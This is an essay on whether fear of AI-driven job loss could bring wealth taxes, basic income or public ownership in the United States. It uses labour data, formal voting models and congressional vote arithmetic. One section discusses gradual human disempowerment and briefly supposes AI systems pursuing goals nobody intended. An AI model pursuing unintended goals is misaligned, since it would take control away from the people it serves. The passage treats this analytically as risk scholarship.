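# Could fear of AI job loss bring large redistribution or nationalisation in a polarised democracy?

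## The measures in question and the fear behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some paid work, and many workers fear that it will soon do much more. Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed remedies ranging from retraining courses to public ownership of the companies. Whether fear of job loss could get the larger remedies passed in a polarised democracy depends on what voters want, how legislatures work and what AI actually does to jobs. In late 2026 the question is most pressing in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters and large new laws are hard to pass. Britain, France, Sweden, Germany and Switzerland have tried steep taxes or public ownership, or have put such measures to a vote.

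### From retraining to nationalisation

Redistribution means taxes and transfers that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people without changing who owns companies. In nationalisation, the state takes over a company or an industry, with or without compensating the owners. Full nationalisation means the state takes all or most of the company or industry. An equity stake is the partial version, in which the state owns some of a company's shares, with or without voting rights. A government can hold these shares directly or through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens.

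A wealth tax applies to what a person owns, while an income tax applies to what they earn in a year. The difference matters for AI because a founder's fortune is mostly shares, which can rise in value by billions without producing taxable income until the founder sells them.

| Measure | What the state does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | Pays for courses; tops up the pay of laid-off workers who take a worse-paid job | Taxpayers in general, at modest expense |
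| Higher income taxes | Takes a larger share of high annual earnings | High earners |
| Wealth tax | Charges a yearly percentage on large fortunes, including unsold shares | Owners of those fortunes |
| Universal cash payments | Sends everyone regular money without a test of need (a "basic income") | Depends on the tax that pays for it |
| Partial public ownership | Acquires equity stakes, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund | Shareholders, or taxpayers if the state pays the market price |
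| Full nationalisation | Takes all or most of a company | Owners, unless the state compensates them |

The ordering from mild to drastic is rough because a measure's size matters as much as its type. A state that buys 5% of a company at the market price affects its owners less than a 90% income tax would. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, even though universal payments seem mild.

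In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own set of policy responses tied to unemployment. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) uses three levels of national unemployment: 5%, 10%, and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, as Fortune (2026) reported. At 10%, the company would put expanded unemployment insurance first. Basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing come in only at the unprecedented level, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company says it is less certain of the right answers at that level.

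AI's effect on work was barely on Washington's policy agenda until 2026, when public anxiety and competition for votes brought a rush of proposals, according to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) from the think tank Brookings. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reports that by June US officials were considering a public stake in AI.

### What would make a measure feasible

Calling a measure feasible may mean that a majority wants it, that it can become law, or that it would last once enacted. A measure can be feasible in one sense but not another. A wealth tax may be popular and still fail in the Senate. A president may strike a deal for the government to take shares in a company, even though hardly any voters asked for it. A tax may pass by one vote and be repealed when the other party takes power. Polls are therefore good evidence of what a majority wants, but poor evidence of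 whether a measure can become law or last.

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. The House decides by simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block a vote by prolonging debate, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Courts can later strike the law down. A wealth tax would face a challenge over whether it is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. Budget measures can avoid the 60-vote requirement through a process called reconciliation. Congress first agrees a budget resolution, and the Senate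 can then pass a bill on taxes and spending by simple majority after limited debate. Senators can object to any provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental, and if the objection holds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. An income tax rise fits this process easily, cash payments fit fairly well, and a law changing who controls a company probably does not fit at all.

The 60-vote threshold is hardest to reach under polarisation, when the parties are far apart on policy and their supporters dislike each other. A party with fewer than 60 seats needs votes from opponents, who may lose their own voters by helping. Whether public opinion becomes law also depends on salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote. A person can sincerely favour taxing AI companies but choose a candidate based on prices or immigration, so legislators risk little by ignoring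 a majority made up of such voters.

### Jobs and AI at the end of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is historically low and one point below the first step on Anthropic's ladder. That rate somewhat overstates the strength of the labour market. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Unemployment fell only because the workforce shrank by about 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to a million. Analysts disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers are running out of people to hire. Whoever is right, a trigger based on the unemployment rate would miss displaced workers who stop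 looking for a job.

The numbers that make headlines come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total, up from 1,265 in October. For the year to November, they named it for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. But Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) put total announced cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% on 2025, with much of the fall in government. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI equal less than one in a thousand American jobs. Challenger records the reasons employers give, which nobody verifies, and some announced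 cuts never happen.

Economists looking for AI's effect on employment mostly compare occupations by their exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. The most discussed result comes from a Stanford paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which used records from the payroll company ADP and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap reflects both a fall of about 11% in this age group's employment in the most exposed occupations and growth of about 10% in the others between November 2022 and June 2026. So even if AI caused the whole gap, it did not eliminate 19% of young people's jobs in those occupations.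 Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, with little change in how many they let go.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim to estimate a causal effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation and state. In exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and then levelled off. The change tracks the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once their model accounts for that, the period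 after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more.

That is strong evidence that the trouble did not begin with ChatGPT's launch, but it is weaker evidence about 2026, because the unemployment records stop in October 2025. Insurance claims also miss many of the people most at issue, because graduates who have never been hired often cannot claim. New graduates' unemployment was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, which interest rates alone do not explain.

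Other researchers find little effect from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, working with Brookings, found that the mix of occupations across the whole labour market stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues cite Danish records that show no measurable effect on earnings, though nearly everyone in some workplaces uses chatbots. The clearest losses are in online freelancing, a small part of the economy. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises studies of online freelance markets, which generally find less demand or lower earnings in easily automated tasks such as writing and translation.

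Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tested whether the findings of no effect rule out an extreme case, in which employers turn every hour saved by AI into lower employment. Employed Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and they reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. The extreme case scores 0.36 on Meng and Chen's scale, which measures the proportional loss of employment per unit of time spent with AI. Their re-estimate of the Budget Lab's comparison can rule out only responses above 0.39, so the data are too imprecise to exclude even the extreme case. The calculation relies on some large assumptions, for instance that all occupations respond alike, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results. Even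 so, "no clear effect" reflects noisy data and offers limited reassurance. The extreme case would be painful but would still fall far short of mass unemployment, because AI saves only about 2% of working hours.

### Why fear runs ahead of the losses

Some of the most alarming warnings about AI have come from the people who build it. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) traced his later statements. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave behind a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May 2026 he was milder, suggesting that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. By June he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and he called for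 wage insurance and universal basic income. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers described their labour-market study as groundwork laid "before meaningful effects have emerged".

These warnings deserve some scepticism. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was by June, benefits if people believe its product can replace expensive workers. Employers also have a motive to overstate AI's role when they explain layoffs. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs actually caused by over-hiring in the pandemic, poor results or cost-cutting. The researchers also think that negative news coverage, much of it based on interviews and personal impressions, has largely shaped public perception.

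Still, a worker who is more afraid than the statistics warrant isn't necessarily mistaken, because the fear is about the next ten years and payroll data only cover the past. If employers respond to AI by not hiring, the damage also won't appear in layoff counts, though graduates and their parents will notice it at once.

Forecasters outside the AI companies expect the large changes later than the companies' leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in the panel's early results that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning of. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer forecasts, from April and May 2026, for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile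 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the median superforecaster said 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly one in five by 2039 and two in five by 2050.

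Those dates are a poor guide to when political pressure might arrive. The definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every such occupation, but software that could do so in only a third of them would already threaten millions of jobs. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

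## Formal models of when voters demand redistribution

Formal models of redistribution derive the tax a voter would choose from what that voter earns or might lose. They are too simple to forecast an election, but they are useful because their assumptions are explicit and because they predict different effects of a wave of automation on voters' demands.

### The median voter's tax rate

The standard model is Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). People differ in productivity and therefore in earnings. The government takes the same share of everyone's earnings and hands the money back in equal payments, so people with below-average earnings can gain. But voters know that a higher tax also leads people to work less, which reduces the earnings available to tax. Each voter therefore has a preferred tax rate, which is higher the less they earn. Under majority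 rule, the voter with the median income decides the rate, because everyone poorer wants one at least as high and everyone richer wants one no higher.

A simplified version makes the rate easy to calculate. Suppose that a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of mean income. The square reflects a standard approximation, that doubling a tax quadruples the loss, which Econlib's *Deadweight loss from taxes is proportional to the square of the tax* derives for a simple market with school algebra. A voter with income y then ends up with

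(1 − t) × y + (t − t²/2) × mean income.

Raising the rate slightly costs this voter an amount proportional to y and brings back an amount proportional to (1 − t) × mean income. The voter wants to stop where the two are equal. For the median voter, that gives

t = 1 − (median income / mean income).

If the median income is 75 and the mean is 100, the median voter prefers a tax rate of 25%. They pay about 19 in tax, get about 22 back and end up with 78. Now suppose automation cuts the median to 50 while profits raise the mean to 120. The voter's preferred rate rises to about 58%, which gives them a net gain of about 20. Even at that rate, they end up with 70, less than the 78 they had before.

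The formula also implies that who loses their job matters a great deal. In an example with five voters, the richest owns the company that automates.

| What happens | The five incomes | Median | Mean | Median voter's preferred rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20, 50, 75, 130, 225 | 75 | 100 | 25% |
| The voter on 50 falls to 10; the owner gains 40 | 10, 20, 75, 130, 265 | 75 | 100 | 25% |
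| The voter on 130 falls to 40; the owner gains 90 | 20, 40, 50, 75, 315 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

When a low-paid worker loses their income, the median voter stays the same and wants the same tax as before. If the owner gains nothing from the change, the median voter's preferred rate falls to about 18%, because there is less income to share. When a well-paid professional drops below the median, a poorer person becomes the median voter. Using only five voters exaggerates this effect, since millions of people in a real electorate would have to cross the median to move it much. But the same logic applies to an electorate of any size, and in this model hardship at the bottom does little to raise the majority's demand for redistribution.

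Meltzer and Richard's model has no capital, saving or uncertainty, and its voters decide a single issue. The lack of capital makes it less suited to AI, whose gains may go largely to shareholders. Meltzer and Richard note that a retired person with a lot of property could rationally support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. Without capital, the model also cannot be used to study wealth taxes or nationalisation. Because it has no uncertainty, it cannot represent fear of job loss either. In the model, someone who expects to lose their job next year wants the same tax today as a colleague on the same pay who feels secure.

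The model also predicts poorly. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested it on American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little evidence that governments redistributed more where inequality grew. Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, compared 18 rich democracies between 1980 and 1995 and found that more unequal countries spent a smaller share of national income on social programmes, the opposite of what the model predicts.

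Luo, Pickering and Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, acknowledge that the data often contradict the theory's basic prediction. They are among the economists who have tried to rescue the theory by separating the sources of inequality. Luo and Zhang, in *Inequality and the Size of US State Government*, found that American states with more inequality in capital income tend to have smaller governments. If AI widens the same kind of inequality, this is a reason to doubt that voters will respond by demanding more redistribution. But the finding is only a correlation, and state governments have a particular reason to avoid taxing the rich heavily, since rich people can move to another state far more easily than to another country.

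Inequality may also weaken the support for redistribution that it is supposed to create. Bénabou (2000), in *Unequal Societies*, models an economy where people cannot freely borrow or buy insurance. Some redistribution, such as public spending on education, can then make people better off on the whole, but political support for it tends to fall as inequality rises, and less redistribution makes the inequality last. Two countries with similar economies can therefore end up with lasting differences in both inequality and redistribution, which is how Bénabou explains the contrast between western Europe and the United States. For the American case, the first explanation listed in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (Bonica, McCarty and colleagues, 2013) is an ideological shift among Republicans and many Democrats towards a form of free-market capitalism that leaves less room for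 government transfers.

### Redistribution as insurance

Fear of job loss can create support for redistribution in models that treat welfare spending as insurance. Moene and Wallerstein divide the population into people who never work, wage earners who may lose their jobs, and high earners whose jobs are safe. The wage earners have the middle incomes and cast the deciding vote. They are willing to pay tax for benefits they don't currently receive, because they may need them later.

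Employed workers give the prospect of being jobless a weight of a / (a + b + r), where a is the rate at which workers lose their jobs, b is the rate at which the jobless find new ones, and r is the rate at which voters discount the future. If one worker in ten loses their job each year, finding another takes six months on average, and voters discount the future at 5% a year, the weight is about 5%. Doubling the rate of job loss raises it to 9%. If the rate of job loss stays at one in ten but the average search takes two years, the weight rises to 15%. So in this model, workers who think they could find similar work soon have little reason to pay for generous benefits, even if AI companies often warn them about layoffs.

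The model also explains why inequality and spending can move in opposite directions. If a rise in inequality cuts wage earners' pay but leaves their risk of losing it unchanged, they gain more from redistribution because the rich now pay a larger share of the cost. But insurance becomes harder to afford because the premium comes out of a smaller wage. The net effect on support depends on who receives the money. If voters dislike risk about as much as most estimates suggest, support rises for benefits that go to people in work and falls for benefits that go to people without it. If voters can choose both the total and its recipients, total spending first falls as inequality grows, then rises once inequality is severe enough.

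AI could therefore raise or lower the same electorate's support for unemployment benefits. If it mainly holds down pay, the model predicts less support for these benefits and more for topping up wages. If it mainly makes jobs less secure, support for unemployment benefits should grow. A universal payment goes to both low-paid workers and the unemployed, so its prospects depend on the balance between these two effects.

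The evidence for this model is better than for Meltzer and Richard's. In Moene and Wallerstein's data, a typical rise in wage inequality (one standard deviation) goes with a fall in spending on insurance against lost income of 0.8% of GDP within five years and 3.3% in the long run. That is large for a category that averaged 10% of GDP. As the theory predicts, *Earnings Inequality and Welfare Spending* found that unemployment, sickness and disability benefits were higher in more equal countries, while pensions, health care and family benefits were largely unrelated to inequality. Neither result shows cause and effect. Moene and Wallerstein did not control for union strength because it is itself a major cause of equal wages, and strong unions may have won both the equal wages and the generous benefits. They also found only weak signs of the fall and later rise in total spending.

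In *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences*, Iversen and Soskice (2001) argue that workers whose skills are useful only in a particular job or industry have more reason to want this insurance than workers with general skills that many employers want. Someone who has invested years in a specific skill faces a long spell of unemployment, or a large pay cut, if they lose their job. Workers with general skills have less to fear and notice the cost of social protection more.

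AI blurs this distinction. Programming and clear writing used to protect people because so many employers wanted them. But software that does the work for one employer can do it for all of them at about the same time. If every employer stops hiring for these skills, they would be no more use in finding a new job than skills only one factory wanted. Many graduates who had little interest in unemployment insurance would then have the same reason to want it as a steelworker.

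### If professionals are at risk first

In most past downturns, the people most likely to lose their jobs were also among the worst paid. Philipp Rehm, Jacob Hacker and Mark Schlesinger argued in 2012 that this overlap limits support for the welfare state, because everyone else sees benefits as something they pay for and will never use. When insecurity also reaches people on good incomes, some of them join the poor in supporting benefits, so support becomes broader and less polarised. The researchers' comparisons of countries, and of different programmes within the United States, fitted this argument.

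AI may weaken the overlap between low income and risk of job loss more than earlier technologies did, because it can do much of the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers before it can do the work of hotel cleaners. Professionals vote at high rates, give money to campaigns and know people in office, so their fear should have more political influence than equal fear among cleaners.

A payment of $1,000 a month would replace only a tenth of a $120,000 salary, so a professional earning that much has more to gain from benefits tied to past earnings, wage insurance, or rules that reserve certain tasks for licensed humans. Many professionals also hold shares through their pensions, which gives them a reason to oppose nationalisation without compensation. They can also save, and Moene and Wallerstein suggest that greater inequality may enlarge the group of voters who would rather insure themselves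 than pay for a public scheme. The insurance models therefore give good reason to expect wider support for social insurance if AI threatens professionals first, but much less reason to expect support for taking wealth from its owners.

### When elections are about something else

The models so far assume that people vote only on taxes and benefits. *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich* (Roemer, 1998) begins with the same assumption to show that it leads to an odd result. If one party represents the poor, the other represents the rich, tax is the only issue and taxes do no economic damage, the party of the poor proposes a tax rate of 100%.

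Roemer then adds a second issue, religion. A poor religious voter must now choose between the party that would raise their income and the party that shares their faith. If religion matters enough to voters, the parties compete mainly for people with middling religious views and set tax policies to suit them. If that group's average income is higher than the population's, both parties can end up proposing no redistribution, even though most voters would gain from it. Race, immigration or national identity can have the same effect as religion.

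In the earlier example, the median voter gained about 3 from their preferred tax before automation and about 20 afterwards. Suppose only one party offers the tax, and this voter would give up 10 to keep that party out of office because of its position on immigration. They would vote against the party before automation but for it afterwards. A large enough economic shock can therefore, in principle, outweigh a cultural division that a modest shock could not.

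Polarisation makes redistribution less likely to win votes across party lines, because voters who intensely dislike the other party need a larger gain before they will switch to it. In the United States, many lower-paid voters support the party that opposes higher taxes on the rich. Roemer's argument is weaker if fear of AI is equally common among both parties' supporters, because either party can then offer redistribution and nobody has to switch parties to get it. Parties can also respond to a shock by talking more about the second issue, for example by blaming foreigners for lost jobs.

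### Concessions made out of fear

In all of these models, redistribution happens because voters want it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, start from societies where most people had no vote, and argue that nineteenth-century elites gave it to them for fear of revolution. Handing out money would not have removed the danger for long, because the poor could organise a revolt only at certain moments and had no guarantee that the payments would continue afterwards. The vote made future redistribution believable by giving them lasting power over taxes.

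A small calculation shows why promising money can fail to prevent a revolt. Suppose elites can afford transfers worth 10 a year, people value each year's payment at 95% of the previous year's, and revolt would be worth 100 to the poor. If elites pay only when threatened, and the threat returns in only one year out of ten, the payments are worth about 29, so the poor revolt. If the poor have the vote and can collect every year, the payments are worth 200, so they don't revolt. If the threat instead returns in eight years out of ten, the payments are worth 162, which is enough to prevent a revolt without giving anyone the vote.

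Workers in a modern democracy already have the vote, so the model does not carry over directly, but the problem of making promises believable remains. A government or a company that fears unrest over AI can announce cash payments and cut them once the threat has passed. Shares in a public fund that already pays dividends to citizens are harder to take back, although a later legislature could still take them. Workers who expect to have less power in ten years have reason to prefer ownership to an annual payment of the same value.

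Historians and political scientists disagree about how much fear of revolt mattered. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) cites Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the 1832 electoral reform, who reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But von Knebel doubts that such fear was the driving force, partly because democracy has little connection across countries with how heavily armed citizens are. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because unarmed citizens can still frighten a government with a general strike or a crowd in the capital. Statistical studies of riots and reform are a better test of their theory.

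### Whether automation weakens workers' bargaining power

Von Knebel gives more weight to two other reasons for sharing power: governments needed mass armies, and employers needed educated workers. AI could remove both needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies the idea to society as a whole. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to keep them running. As AI takes over more of the work, human influence over these institutions could decline gradually, without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough.

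*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would be in a similar position to the rulers of some oil states under the "resource curse". Those rulers live on oil revenue and have little need to keep their citizens productive or content. Strikes work because they stop production, which they wouldn't do if software did the work. Workers also pay most of the taxes, and roughly four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes. A government that collected the same sum from a few AI companies would have more reason to worry about those companies than about the unemployed.

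If this is right, it undercuts the models above. In Meltzer and Richard's model, people who don't work still have full votes and want the tax rate that raises the most revenue, so mass unemployment should produce very large transfers. But on the leverage argument, those votes would count for less and less, because the people in power could ignore, weaken or eventually abolish them with few consequences. AI would also make revolt less of a threat if, as von Knebel expects, automated armies and cheaper surveillance make repression easier.

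In response to *Gradual Disempowerment*, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labour has no value. But it finds little argument that the people who run governments and AI companies would lose power too, unless AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended. That objection is important for humanity's survival, but it concedes the main point about redistribution, because displaced workers would have nothing to bargain with if a few owners and officials held power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions scenarios of this kind because they assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose control. Voters who are losing their jobs are one thing that could interrupt that advance.

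Pensioners are a more practical counterexample, because they cannot strike and pay little payroll tax, yet few groups do better out of elected governments. Meltzer and Richard count the rising number of retired voters among the reasons that redistribution grew. But pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to retire, so the people paying for pensions have their own reasons to keep them. A large class of permanently unemployed people might not have such allies. Norway is a better answer to the comparison with oil states. It was an established democracy when it struck oil, and its government put much of the revenue into a public fund. A windfall's political effects seem to depend heavily on the institutions already in place.

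The objection about timing seems the most important for the near future. An earlier essay making a similar case, *Is democracy a fad*, predicts that democracy will recede over the next several centuries, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as unlikely but very damaging. In 2026 generative AI saves American workers only about 2% of their hours, so employers and governments still depend on them almost completely. Fear of displacement can rise years before displacement happens, and during those years workers can still strike and withhold their votes, and they still pay most of the taxes. If the leverage argument is correct, workers are best placed to win a tax or a public stake during those years, and would have the least bargaining power if they waited until mass unemployment proved the need.

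## Theories of how policy changes, and how they have been tested

Workers may have the most bargaining power before AI takes their jobs, but to use it they need a legislature to pass a law. In the median-voter models, the deciding voter's preferred policy takes effect at once. Political scientists who study lawmaking start instead from the fact that most proposals fail, including many that a majority supports.

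### The votes a bill has to win

Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that passing a law in Congress usually takes more than a simple majority. Supporters also need the sixtieth senator to end prolonged debate (a filibuster) and, if the president vetoes the bill, the members who complete two-thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel called these decisive legislators pivots. His model places everyone on a line from less to more of some policy. Legislators support a bill only if it brings policy closer to the point they prefer than the status quo, the policy that stays in force if no new law passes. A pivot at point p, facing a status quo at a lower point q, will therefore accept any policy between q and 2p − q.

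Suppose current law is at 30 on a redistribution scale from 0 to 100. The median legislator wants 60, the filibuster pivot wants 35, the veto-override pivot wants 25, and the president opposes any rise. No bill passes, because although the filibuster pivot would accept up to 40, the president would veto the increase and the override pivot, who already finds current law too generous, would let the veto stand.

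Now suppose that AI puts many people out of work who don't qualify for existing benefits. The law's text stays the same, but its effect falls from 30 to 10, a process called policy drift. The override pivot is now 15 points from the status quo and will accept anything up to 40, which is equally far on the other side. The median legislator still wants 60 but settles for 40. If polarisation has moved the override pivot to 12, however, that member is only 2 points from the status quo and will accept nothing above 14.

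| Situation | Effect of current law | Override pivot | President | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 25 | Opposed | 30 (nothing passes) |
| Job loss erodes the law's effect | 10 | 25 | Opposed | 40 |
| The same, after polarisation | 10 | 12 | Opposed | 14 |
| President changes sides, no erosion | 30 | Not needed | In favour | 40 |
| President changes sides, with erosion | 10 | Not needed | In favour | 60 |

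Mild drift does little for supporters of redistribution. If the law's effect falls from 30 to 22, the override pivot accepts no more than 28, which is still less than the original 30. Congress ends up with a more generous policy than the original only if the effect drops below 20. In this model, a slow decline in graduate hiring could continue for years and lead Congress to restore at most part of what the law had lost.

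Actual job losses erode existing law, but fear of future losses leaves it unchanged, so fear can only help by changing what the pivots want. For example, it could alarm the override pivot's voters so much that the member's preferred point moves from 25 to 35. That member probably represents a safe Republican state or district, and may worry more about a primary challenger than about the general election.

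Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is common even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and that the bills that do pass usually have support from both parties. This surprised people who blamed gridlock on divided government. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, moderate policies are also hard to move, and when policy does move, it often moves a long way. Postwar lawmaking partly supports the model. Both pivots help explain which laws passed, but the filibuster pivot explains little in the years before the 1970s, when senators filibustered much less.

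The model's weak point is its single line, because real bills combine issues. A senator who dislikes a tax on AI companies might accept it in return for farm aid or a new naval contract. The model also covers only changes that need a new law. A president who buys company shares with money Congress has already approved may not have to satisfy any pivot.

George Tsebelis extended the same reasoning to other countries in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Constitutions create some, such as the American president, and party politics creates others, such as a small party that keeps a coalition in office. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. An extra veto player whose views fall between those of the others makes no difference, because it will accept whatever they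 can agree on.

By this reasoning, a British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons could nationalise a company far faster than an American one, and its successor could sell the company just as fast. A German government often needs the agreement of a coalition partner and of the chamber that represents the states. Swiss voters can force a referendum on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures, which in effect makes the electorate a veto player.

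Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart politically passed fewer significant laws. Counting laws gives good evidence of how often policy changes, but not of how far or in which direction. On redistribution, Evelyne Huber, Charles Ragin and John Stephens found in 1993 that rich democracies with more veto points (places where one body or bloc can stop a change) tended to have smaller welfare states.

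### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, while President Trump remains in office until January 2029. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) gave the House count on 22 November. Later results raised it to at least 260, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come. In the Senate, Democrats and the two independents who sit with them will have 56 seats. The arithmetic below assumes that every member votes.

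| Step | Votes needed | Democratic side | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 |
| Pass a budget bill in the Senate by reconciliation | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| End a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about a sixth. Both figures assume that Democrats stay united, which is unlikely on a steep tax. Eight of the nine Senate seats they gained are in states that Trump won in 2024. To reach fifty-one votes for a tax rise, they would need at least one of the six most reluctant members of their caucus.

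The election also moved the pivots less than the seat count suggests. Susan Collins of Maine was probably already among the sixty senators most open to redistribution, so replacing her with a Democrat adds a seat without changing who casts the sixtieth vote. Roger Marshall of Kansas probably was not among them, so his defeat does bring the sixtieth vote closer to the Democrats.

In Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Binder says that few senators sit in the ideological middle, so a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more. This fits the pivot model well. If she is right, a bill that can break a filibuster may also come close to surviving a veto, but only because its sponsors have already given up much of what they wanted.

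The most likely Republican votes on AI may come from senators who have worked with Democrats on corporate power and technology, rather than from moderates. *FOUR REPUBLICAN VOTES TO GET THINGS DONE* (Crawford, 2026) names Josh Hawley, Jim Banks, Bernie Moreno and Eric Schmitt. This is a commentator's guess, and a senator who wants to restrain technology companies doesn't necessarily want to tax them and redistribute the money.

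Trump has said he will use the veto freely. On election night he posted a picture of a red hat with "VETO" on it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *The new battle for Congress*. Republicans will sometimes vote against him, as they did when Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in 2021, but defence bills have broad support in both parties. In January 2026 House Republicans voted to sustain his vetoes. Lotz also notes that Trump could quietly let a popular bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days.

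Reconciliation, the budget process that needs only a simple Senate majority, removes the filibuster pivot but leaves the veto in place. In the worked example, where the president is opposed, it changes none of the results because the override pivot was already the binding one. The historical record is consistent with this. Congress has considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). Presidents signed 24 and vetoed four, and one failed in the Senate. President Clinton issued three of the vetoes and President Obama one, and Congress overrode none of them, according to the service's earlier report, *The Budget Reconciliation Process*.

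Democrats have considered using reconciliation knowing that Trump could veto the bill. Political Wire's *Top Democrat Plans to Dare Trump to Veto Popular Bills* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Representative Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania was considering a reconciliation bill on living costs in November. Political Wire's *Democrats Weigh Reconciliation Bill, Even if It's Doomed* (2026) excerpts a Politico article reporting that progressives also wanted to force a confrontation this way. Binder calls reconciliation under these conditions "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool". She also doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, since that would not get a bill past Trump and could help a later Republican majority.

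With a supportive president, reconciliation would let the median legislator in the example move policy from 30 to 60 in one bill, with no drift and no votes from the other party. But the bill could not include provisions whose budgetary effect is incidental. It also could not change Social Security's retirement, survivors' or disability programmes, so Congress could not use them to deliver a new payment. Finally, no provision could add to the deficit after the years that the bill covers, so permanent cash payments would need permanent funding.

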